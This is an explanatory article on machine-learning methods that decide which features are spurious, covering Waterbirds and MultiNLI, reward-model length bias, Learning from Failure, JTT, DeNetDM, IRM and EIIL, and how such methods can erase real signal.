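# Training methods that decide which features are spurious, and the real signal they can erase

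## What makes a feature spurious, and who decides

A machine learning model predicts a label, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or whether a film review is favorable, from features of its input. A feature is any property of the input that helps the model predict, such as a word, a background, or a length. Some features correlate with the label in the training data but not where the model is used. Researchers call these features spurious and have built many training methods to keep models from relying on them. Some methods need a person to identify the misleading feature. Others infer it from what a model learns first, from groups that an algorithm finds in the data, from what a second network can predict, or from how a score changes with length. If the inference is wrong or only partly right, the method removes useful information along with the misleading feature.

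### Birds, backgrounds and negation

The standard image example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The background is the spurious feature, and the bird is the core feature, meaning that its link with the label holds where the model will be used.

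Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction for input xᵢ gets further from its label yᵢ. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image model this way. It fitted every training image, including the 56 exceptions, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images. They then split the data into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The model's accuracy on the group where it did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%.

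Their text example is MultiNLI, a crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The suspect feature is a negation word in the hypothesis ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). According to the group counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 76.1% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, against 30.0% of the pairs without one. Ordinary training gave 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% on the worst of the six groups. Worst-group accuracy has since become the usual score for methods in this field (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, 2024).

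### Whose judgment it is

In both datasets, a person chose which attribute to distrust. Nothing in the pixels marks the lake as less legitimate evidence than the beak. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, but machine learning researchers seldom use this criterion. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that only 12 (4%) took a causal view. Far more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it would not generalize to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did social or ethical harm (28%), or was one that a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

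A causal criterion would not settle which features are spurious. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, and neither causes the other, yet a model could predict tides from brightness reasonably well. Bell and Wang, who give this example, conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer intends and expects, and is rarely a property of the data. The Waterbirds dataset, for instance, rests on the assumption that the background is irrelevant, but someone trying to identify a distant bird would count the lake as evidence.

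Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used. It is spurious if its link with the label in the training data can't be relied on there. One chest X-ray model that Bell and Wang discuss had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Hospitals place the token differently, so its position indicates the hospital and therefore the local rate of pneumonia. That may help on further scans from the same hospitals, but there is no reason to expect it to help at a new one. The literature calls each hospital an environment or domain, meaning a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, within which correlations are stable.

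Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a feature spurious if it predicts the label without capturing what they want to measure, such as story quality. They run statistical tests on each candidate feature, then ask a language model, rather than a person, for a yes-or-no verdict.

### Irrelevant and necessary features

Some formal definitions imply that deleting a spurious feature can do no harm. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), Joshi, Pan and He argue that many of the features researchers call spurious in language do not fit this definition.

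A review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is still positive if the director's name is blanked out, so the name is an irrelevant feature that a model can safely drop. In contrast, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but if "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be. The word is a necessary feature because a reader must know it to get the label right, although it does not settle the label alone.

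Joshi and colleagues make the distinction exact with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Write F for the feature, f for its value in the example at hand, and Y(F = f) for the label the example would have had if someone had set the feature to f. The probability of necessity is

PN = P( Y(F ≠ f) ≠ y | F = f, context, Y = y )

In words: among examples that have the feature and the label y, how often would the label change if the feature changed? For "not" in the sentence about the differential it is high, and for Spielberg's name it is close to zero. The probability of sufficiency is

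PS = P( Y(F = f) = y | F ≠ f, context, Y ≠ y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often adding a feature would produce a label in examples that have neither. The phrase "the movie is brilliant" has high PS because adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. "Not" has low PS because its effect depends on the words around it. PS and the probability of necessity (PN) are both averages over contexts. The spuriousness of a feature is 1 − PS. Irrelevant features have low PN and low PS, while necessary ones have high PN and low PS.

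The scheme has acknowledged limitations. Context can change the effect of almost any feature in language, so strictly speaking every feature is somewhat spurious, and in practice one has to accept a "high enough" PS. A feature can also play a different role in a particular example than it usually does. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking "This will not work!", removing "not" leaves the contradiction in place. If a review puts a film on a level with *Titanic*, that title determines the verdict. Nobody can observe what the label would have been if a feature had been different, so estimating PN and PS means altering texts, for instance by having a language model replace a word, and having a human read the results.

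A necessary feature can also be misleading, which makes it hard to correct for. Joshi and colleagues point out that crowd workers asked for a contradiction tend simply to negate the premise, so the link between negation and contradiction in such data comes partly from meaning and partly from the annotators' habit. A correction method should remove only the effect of the habit, but removing the whole feature discards the meaning too. When Joshi and colleagues removed features in an experiment, accuracy fell sharply for a necessary feature and hardly at all for an irrelevant one.

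### Erased signal

A definition of the loss has to cover all these cases. Let X be the input, Y the label, and Z the representation, meaning whatever a model retains of X after the correction. Signal is lost when

I(Y; X | Z) > 0 on the data of actual use.

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula measures how much better somebody who already has Z could predict the label by going back to the original input. If going back would not help, the loss is zero and Z is a sufficient representation, which *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) writes as p(y | x) = p(y | R(x)), where R(x) is the representation of x. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves that when Z depends only on X, the loss equals I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y), the information before minus the information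 after. Ordinary training discards information too, so the signal erased by a correction is the loss beyond what ordinary training would have caused.

An artificial task from Joshi and colleagues shows why the formula conditions on Z. Each input is a string of ten symbols, and the label is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the first two symbols match, or the symbol 2 occurs somewhere in the string. Suppose each is true half the time, independently of the other. Then the presence of a 2 carries no information about the label on its own, so testing features one at a time would suggest that deleting it is harmless. But if the representation Z retains only whether the first two symbols match, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given Z. I(Y; X | Z) is therefore one bit, the label's entire entropy.

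The phrase "on the data of actual use" matters just as much. By the group counts, knowing the background removes about 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the label in the Waterbirds training set. It removes none in the test set, where Sagawa and colleagues put each kind of bird on land and on water equally often. If a picture is too blurred to show the bird, deleting the background therefore loses much of the information about the label when measured on the training data, but none on data like the test set. Training data can also understate the loss. If every training waterbird had been on water and every landbird on land, a representation that kept the background and discarded the bird would show no loss on the training data but would be useless on the test set.

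Mutual information measures how strongly a feature and a label are related, but not in which direction. If most waterbirds appeared on land after deployment, the background would still be informative, but a model that had learned the old link would make more errors by using it. Lost information would therefore have improved prediction only if the model could have learned the right link. The measure also ignores what a given model can extract, as Bell and colleagues note for mutual information between attributes and labels. For example, color may predict the label in a set of tinted digits, but a model that receives only grayscale images cannot use it.

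### Reward models and length

Language models bring in a further case, with length where Waterbirds has background. A reward model is a model trained on human or AI preferences to score responses, and developers use its scores to train another language model, the policy, which learns to produce responses that earn a high reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual form, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

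P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Only differences count, since adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The data record which response won and not why, so whatever winners tend to share can end up raising the score.

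Responses that win preference comparisons tend to be longer, for both good and bad reasons. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of a response into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written to be detailed did better than the originals, while concise answers and answers made of three copies of the original did worse. Padding and useful detail both add words, so a word count cannot separate them. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of cases.

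Length bias should therefore be defined narrowly, as a reward model's tendency to score by length when the quality of the content is held fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard, requiring that verbosity alone not lead a reward model to favor a wrong answer, but not that the model be neutral about length in general. Controlling for length outright changes what the researcher is measuring. As Spangher and colleagues observe of their own corrections, a model fitted within bands of similar length predicts choices among texts of similar length.

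### How much the designers tell a method

Correction methods differ in how much their designers decide in advance about which features are spurious. The table orders the methods by how much information they are given, from most to least.

| Approach | What the designers supply | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known groups | The spurious attribute of every training example | How to balance the groups |
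| Reward correction | Usually the name of the feature, such as length | How the reward moves with it, and how much of that to remove |
| Adversarial invariance | An attribute or environment label | Which features carry it |
| Learned debiasing | Inputs and labels only | Which features or examples mislead |

Training on known groups is the standard of comparison for the other three. Sagawa and colleagues minimized the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss and, with early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Approximate group information also helped. On a set of celebrity faces where hair color was the label and gender the spurious attribute, they supplied "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, together with four distracting attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they supplied gender itself and 37.8%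 for ordinary training.

Reward correction methods sit near the same end, though they vary. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) starts from a list of named features: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Fein and colleagues supply pairs of concise and verbose correct answers and use them to find the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates the two, so they don't need to know how reward varies with length. *CoLD* (2025), a correction for models that score mathematical reasoning, combines a fixed penalty on length with a learned estimate of the reward that comes from wordy style. Its designers add noise to the estimate's input features to keep it from capturing the reasoning itself, which would erase real signal, but the fixed penalty has no similar safeguard.

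In adversarial invariance, the designers supply a label such as the hospital. They train a second network to predict that label from the main model's representation, and train the main model to make the prediction fail. They do not specify which features reveal the hospital. If one hospital treats sicker patients, signs of illness also reveal it, so training pressures the model to remove them along with the metal token. Methods that look for relations that are stable across environments depend on the same kind of label, which can contain too little information to identify those relations. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not reveal which part of the input is stable.

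Learned debiasing has the least information about which features are spurious. Given only images and labels, the lake and the beak both predict "waterbird", and the method needs a further assumption to prefer one of them. A popular assumption is that the spurious feature is easier to learn. Earlier studies that Bell and colleagues review found that models learn a spurious correlation when it is simpler to learn than the intended function, which suggests that the features a model learns first should be distrusted.

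## Treating what a model learns first as the shortcut

A misleading correlation in the training data does not always harm a model. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) showed this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own color. When the label was the digit and 99% of the training images had the usual color, ordinary training reached 50.3% accuracy on test images whose colors were independent of the digits, compared with 96.4% when the training data lacked the correlation. When the label was the color and the digit was the misleading feature, accuracy was 99.97% with the correlation and 100% without it. The pattern was similar for photographs of objects with added snow, fog or other corruption. The correlation cut accuracy at naming the object from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy at naming the corruption only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

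They argue that a correlation does harm only when the misleading feature is easier to learn than the core feature, and the training curves support this. In the harmful cases, the loss on images that fit the correlation fell quickly to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and came down only later. In the harmless cases, the two curves were almost the same. A designer who accepts this explanation can look for a misleading feature without knowing what it is, by checking which examples a model gets right early in training.

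### Why the misleading feature comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, state the assumption as an inequality, which they derive for a simplified model of a wide neural network. Write β_s for the strength of the spurious feature, β_c for the strength of the core feature, and α for the share of training examples that fit the correlation. The spurious feature dominates early training if

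β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

At α = 0.95, the value for Waterbirds, the background has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird, compared with twice as strong at α = 0.75. If the inequality holds, then for a period early in training the examples that fit the correlation have a loss below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% for each class) and the exceptions have a loss above it, so the loss alone separates the two groups.

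*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) explains why the core feature then lags behind. Once part of the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as the data allow, most examples have a low loss and contribute little to further learning. In the paper's analysis, the gradient toward the core feature shrinks to 4α(1 − α) of what it would be without the correlation, which is about a fifth (0.19) at α = 0.95.

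Real networks can behave this way. Fazla and Hashemi separated the birds in the Waterbirds images from their backgrounds and recorded a network's output for each part during training. For landbirds on land, the largest group, the network's output for the background settled much sooner than its output for the bird.

### Learning from Failure, step by step

Nam and colleagues built their method, also called Learning from Failure, on this delay. They train two networks at the same time on the same data. The biased model is meant to learn only the easy feature, and the debiased model is the one they want to use.

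The biased model minimizes the generalized cross-entropy loss

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1, here 0.7. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The difference lies in the gradient, which equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example that the model already gets right with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence on the parameters, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The model therefore learns mainly from examples it already gets right. Early in training those are the ones that the easy feature explains, so the initial preference feeds on itself. On Colored MNIST the biased model got every usually colored image right and did little better than guessing on the exceptions. An ordinarily trained network got about half of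 the exceptions right.

The debiased model minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight:

w = loss_biased / (loss_biased + loss_debiased)

Both losses are cross-entropy losses, smoothed over recent training steps. If the biased model has a loss of 2.0 on an unusually colored image and the debiased model has a loss of 0.5, the image's weight is 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.8. An image in the usual color, with losses of 0.1 and 0.4, has a weight of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, so the unusually colored image counts four times as much.

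This procedure makes color less useful during training, but it doesn't delete color from the images or the representation. If 95% of the images fit the correlation and each had a weight of 0.2, and the other 5% each had a weight of 0.8, the fitting images would make up 83% of the total weight instead of 95%. To remove the correlation completely, each exception would need 171 times the weight of a fitting image, because the exceptions for each digit are spread over nine other colors.

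The method worked well on the problems Nam and colleagues designed it for. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, it raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Training on known groups, with the color of every image supplied, reached 59.7%. On the celebrity faces, with hair color as the label, the method raised average accuracy over the four groups from 70.3% to 84.2%, while training on known groups reached 85.4%. The amplification step was essential. When Nam and colleagues instead trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy on Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, the debiased model's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as with no correction.

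They acknowledge that the method still needs a person to judge whether the bias in a dataset follows the easy-first pattern. It also needs some exceptions to that bias in the training data.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, uses the same idea with less machinery. It trains an ordinary model, stops early, and collects every training example that the model gets wrong into an error set E. Then it trains a new model on

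Σ (loss on examples outside E) + u · Σ (loss on examples in E)

where u is a factor greater than 1. Take a dataset like Waterbirds, with two labels and two backgrounds. If 95% of the examples of each label fit the correlation and E contains exactly the other 5%, then u = 19 balances the two. A larger factor makes the spurious feature point the wrong way in the weighted data.

The results depend on u and on when the early model stops, and the training data do not show which values work well for either. JTT tunes both on validation data with group labels, so a person has to decide that the background is the feature to distrust and label it. "No group labels" therefore describes only the training set. Published comparisons are often unclear about this. Fazla and Hashemi list both JTT and Learning from Failure as using group labels in validation, while *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues,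 2025) lists JTT as using none.

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, JTT raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, from 31.2% to 60.4%, but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 75.2%. Some of that drop may come from giving up cues that happened to work in this test set and would fail in another hospital. The averages don't show how much of the drop comes from this and how much from losing real signs of disease.

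### When the easy feature is the core feature

In the swapped version of Colored MNIST, the label is color, which is also what a network learns first, so a feature learned first is not always spurious. Li and colleagues make the same objection to methods that treat simple features as spurious, arguing that these methods fail if the task changes from naming digits to naming colors.

With clean data the damage could be small, because the biased and debiased models would both learn color, their losses would be similar, and most weights would stay near 0.5. Label errors make it worse. Suppose the task is to separate red digits from green ones, and 1% of the images have the wrong label. An early model that has learned color gets exactly those images wrong, so JTT puts them in its error set. With u = 20, wrong labels make up 17% of the training weight. With u = 99 they make up half, and color no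 longer helps predict the label. Validation data with group labels would expose this failure, which is why the human decision in the tuning matters so much.

Giving more weight to an early model's errors can also weaken features that the task needs. The word "not" is easy to detect, so an early model is likely to use it as a sign of contradiction in MultiNLI. It then misclassifies some pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Giving those pairs more weight weakens the whole link between negation and contradiction, including both the part that comes from meaning and the part that comes from the annotators' habit. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, JTT raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 68.1% to 72.6% and lowered average accuracy from 82.1% to 78.6%. Some of the lost accuracy had depended on the annotators' habit rather than on meaning, because the test pairs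 come from annotators with the same habit.

### When both features are equally hard

Qiu and colleagues tested whether these methods find the right examples. They built artificial data that let them set each feature's difficulty. Every input is a string of +1s and −1s. A function of one part of the string determines the label, and a simpler function of another part agrees with the label most of the time.

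In one version, both functions are parities, each the product of all the symbols in its part. Knowing only some of the symbols doesn't help predict the product, so a network learns the simpler parity in a sudden burst, well before the harder one. The other version uses staircase functions, which add up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on and take the sign of the total. A network can learn these a step at a time, and it learned the spurious and core functions together, with no point in training when it had learned only one of them.

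To score a method, Qiu and colleagues compared the set A of examples that it flagged with the set B of true exceptions:

Jaccard score = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment score = |A ∩ B| / |A|

If a method flags 100 examples, 60 of them correctly, and there are 100 true exceptions, the containment score is 0.60 and the Jaccard score is 60 / 140 = 0.43. JTT and a similar method called SPARE did well on the parities. On a hard staircase task, and on images that pair a cat or dog (the label) with a truck or car (the spurious feature), the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 no matter when the early model stopped training. Even with the best stopping time, retraining on the flagged examples gave worst-group accuracies of 42% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

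The corrected models also did worse than models trained without correction. Qiu and colleagues measured how well predictions matched the core feature on balanced data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. On the staircase task, ordinary training scored 0.56, while models corrected using four methods for finding the exceptions scored between −0.31 and 0.28. Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data gave 0.62, so the ordinary network had learned a good deal about the core feature. The corrected models made much less use of it.

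These results also complicate the claim that only easier features do harm. A spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature still slowed the learning of the core feature considerably. A correlation can therefore be harmful even if the model doesn't learn it early enough for these methods to detect. Qiu and colleagues add that popular test datasets, including Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, have spurious features much simpler than their core features, which favors the assumption that a model learns the shortcut first.

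On real text data, including MultiNLI, the methods were poor at flagging the true exceptions. JTT still improves worst-group accuracy there, so better accuracy does not prove that a method found the right examples. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which just balancing the classes did about as well.

### When the exceptions are errors or hard cases

A model can also be slow to learn an example because its label is wrong. Nam and colleagues compare their training curves to an earlier finding that networks fit randomly labeled examples late. They present this as support, but the finding also means a high early loss has at least two possible causes.

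For Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues took the generalized cross-entropy loss, along with the value q = 0.7, from a 2018 paper on training with noisy labels. That paper used the loss to reduce the influence of poorly fitted examples because their labels were probably wrong. Learning from Failure instead treats poorly fitted examples as the ones the debiased model should learn from most.

The weight formula cannot distinguish the two cases. If both models have a loss of 3.0 on a mislabeled image, its weight is 0.5, already more than the 0.2 of the usual image in the earlier example. If the debiased model then memorizes the wrong label and its loss drops to 0.3, the weight rises to 0.91. A correctly labeled photograph of a bird half hidden by reeds can also get a high weight, which may be useful, although the background isn't the reason for it.

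### Which network to distrust

Several methods use a deliberately limited network to find the spurious feature, on the reasoning that a weak model can learn only the shortcut. Nam and colleagues describe earlier work in which a small-capacity model captured texture in images, and the main model then had to learn something independent of it.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) argue the reverse in *DeNetDM*, that deeper networks lean toward the spurious feature and shallower ones retain more of the core feature. They base this on a feature's rank, roughly the number of independent dimensions needed to represent it. A digit's shape needs more dimensions than its color. For features that predict the label equally well, their upper bound on the probability that a feature of rank r survives to depth d is proportional to r^(−d). The bound for a rank-2 feature is therefore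 3.4 times the bound for a rank-3 feature at depth 3, and 7.6 times at depth 5.

They checked this on Colored MNIST by testing how well a simple classifier could read color and digit from networks of different depths. In untrained networks, both became harder to read with depth, the digit more quickly than the color. Early in training, color became easy to read at every depth, but the three-layer network retained more information about the digit than the five-layer one.

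DeNetDM adds the features of a deep and a shallow network and trains the sum to predict the label. On Colored MNIST, the deep network comes to specialize in color, which leaves the digit to the shallow one. A third network then learns to complement the frozen deep network and imitate the shallow one. When 0.5% of the training images were exceptions to the link between color and digit, DeNetDM reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for Learning from Failure and 53.0% for JTT. On photographs of human actions with 1% exceptions, it reached 73.8%, while Learning from Failure (57.7%) did no better than ordinary training.

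Both claims about network size may be right in their own settings, since a small network that responds mostly to local texture differs from a shallow one that takes in the whole digit. But they imply opposite advice about which network to distrust, and someone with an unfamiliar dataset would have to choose between them. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues chose their settings using a small validation set labeled for the spurious attribute. Their theory concerns rank rather than spuriousness, so if color were the label, it would predict that the deep network specializes in color, which would then be the core feature.

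### Newer signs of a shortcut

Fazla and Hashemi stay closest to the original idea. They identify exceptions by their high loss in a deliberately biased model, averaged over the whole training run. After each pass through the data, they set an example's weight to exp(−loss / median loss), so an example with zero loss has a weight of 1 and one with the median loss has 0.37. They then freeze the biased model and train a second model to add what the first lacks, which gives a separate score for how hard the core feature is in each example. Finally, they select a subset of the data and train an ordinary model on it. With 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST was 83.4%, compared with 56.6% for class-balanced training on all of it. The method also did well on UrbanCars-B, a dataset of cars. It fills larger subsets with the examples whose core features are easiest. That makes the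 model less likely to rely on the background, but it also discards images of unusual birds on usual backgrounds, which may contain information the model needs.

Li and colleagues look for spurious features using where examples lie in feature space rather than when the model learns them. They average the features of each class to find its center, and treat an example that lies nearer to another class's center as a sign of a spurious feature. Within each class, they separate these examples from the rest and use the midpoint of the two groups' averages to estimate the class's features without the bias. They then learn a rescaling of the features that moves every example toward its class's midpoint, and retrain the classifier.

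They call their assumption independent of the task because it requires the spurious feature to be strong rather than simple. In their mathematical model, the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength B, and a share ρ of examples fits the correlation. The test works if B²(2ρ − 1) > 1, which has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's inequality. A waterbird that merely looks like a landbird can also lie nearer the wrong center.

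Li and colleagues also tested their method on the celebrity faces with the roles swapped, so that gender was the label and hair color the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, and average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. The method did not collapse, but it lost more average accuracy than it gained for the worst group. Their heat maps show attention moving from the hair to the face, which they interpret as removing a hair-color bias. That is correct for the swapped task, but in the standard task hair color is the label, so the same shift would move attention away from the core feature.

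Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, first train a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to break each image into separate concepts. They then train a simple classifier on the concepts and treat those that activate it most strongly as spurious. A person can inspect the result by changing the selected concept in an image. In a face, this changed the apparent gender and little else. But a core feature that is easy to learn would also activate the classifier strongly, so the method could treat it as spurious. On the training faces, the inferred attribute matched the true one for 98.7% of the images in one group and 50.3% in another. To protect useful information, they learn the label and the spurious attribute in separate branches and remove from each branch the directions that the other's classifier uses.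 On Waterbirds, this design reached 83.3% worst-group accuracy with the inferred attribute and 90.4% with the true one. Adding groups from a second inference method brought the full system to 90.8%.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) looks for spurious concepts in a trained model without retraining it. The method splits the model's internal activations into concepts and computes the small change in activations that would correct each mistake. If correcting a missed waterbird adds a concept, and correcting a landbird mistaken for a waterbird removes it, the method treats that concept as spurious. The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still has a waterbird's body, so the missing concept was probably the water. This reasoning fails when the waterbird is badly lit or half hidden, because the evidence of the bird itself is then weak.

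In their tests on Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had a mean correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On the celebrity faces, the flagged concepts had a mean correlation of 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for the others. The method had therefore found directions that affect the model's decisions but only partly coincide with gender, though suppressing them still improved performance on the worst group.

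The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after correction. The starting accuracies differ because the papers use different networks and training procedures. For comparison, training on known groups reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on the celebrity faces, according to figures Li and colleagues collected.

| Method | Where labels of the spurious attribute enter | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces |
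|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, as reported by Li and colleagues | Choice of settings | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| Depth, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues | Choice of settings | Not tested | 47.0% → 81.0% |
| Class centers, Li and colleagues | None reported | 72.6% → 91.1% | 47.2% → 84.3% |
| Data selection, Fazla and Hashemi | None reported | 81.2% → 91.9% | Not tested |
| Diffusion concepts, Zhao and colleagues | Choice of the final model | 75.0% → 90.8% | 67.4% → 91.8% |
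| Gradient probes, Vitry and colleagues | Check on the threshold for flagging a concept | Up to 17.9 points higher | Up to 10.4 points higher |

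## Inferring hidden environments, and why the data alone cannot settle the choice

Learning from Failure and its relatives find misleading features by tracking how a network learns. Other methods check whether a feature's link with the label stays the same when the conditions of data collection change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a photo collection in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show a pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green backgrounds then varies by country, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which discards the information about which links vary.

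### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data that somebody has already divided into environments. It searches for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier, working from Φ(X), is the best possible one in every environment at once. For the usual loss functions, this is the same as requiring

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment 1] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment 2]

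for every value h that occurs in both. Two inputs with the same representation must have the same expected label, whichever environment they come from. A representation that ignores the input altogether can also meet this requirement, so the method minimizes prediction error at the same time.

In a small regression problem from the paper, the rule keeps one feature and drops another. X₁ is a random number with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both. The best prediction from the two features together is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. Because these weights differ, using both features breaks the rule, and IRM drops X₂. In the first environment this raises the mean squared error from 0.91 to 10. Dropping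 X₂ makes sense if it could behave in any way in a new environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues assume. If X₂ still followed Y as closely there, dropping it would erase a lot of real signal.

X₁ survives because it causes Y, while X₂ is an effect of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues generalize this link between invariance and causation. A predictor is invariant across all environments that don't change how Y arises if and only if it uses only Y's direct causes.

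The rule is hard to optimize as it stands, so in practice they minimize

Σ over e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, Φ now gives the prediction directly, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the objective adds a penalty. λ sets the penalty's weight.

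Invariant Risk Minimization tests its method, IRM, on a two-color version of the handwritten digits. Each label marks the digit as 0–4 or 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the shape matches the label in 75% of images. The color matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. On the test set, ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy and IRM 66.9%, compared with 73.0% for a model given grayscale digits.

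### Splitting the data with a biased model

Few datasets come with a record of their environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn against inventing environments carelessly. A random split is useless because both parts follow the same distribution, and a split on an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable link that the method is supposed to find.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced EIIL, a method that infers the environments from inputs and labels alone. It first trains an ordinary model and freezes it as a reference. It then gives each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 or environment 2, and adjusts these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible. Finally, it discards the reference and trains a new model to be invariant across the two inferred environments, using either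 IRM or training on the worst group.

If the reference model relies on color, the split that most violates the invariance rule puts all images whose color matches the label in one environment and the rest in another. Color then predicts the label perfectly in the first environment and is always wrong in the second. No single classifier that uses color can be best in both, so training for invariance produces a classifier that ignores it.

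On the colored digits, EIIL reached 68.4% on the test set, slightly more than the 65.5% that IRM reached with the original environments in the same comparison, because the inferred split makes the contrast in color as stark as possible. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for training on known groups. On detecting toxic online comments, where models do badly on comments that mention certain identities, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. For the comments test, Creager and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy.

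How well EIIL works depends on what the reference model has learned. On Waterbirds, partly trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, and Creager and colleagues suspect this is because models trained in the ordinary way rely mainly on the background early in training. EIIL therefore rests on much the same assumption as Learning from Failure, that the feature that is easier to learn is the spurious one.

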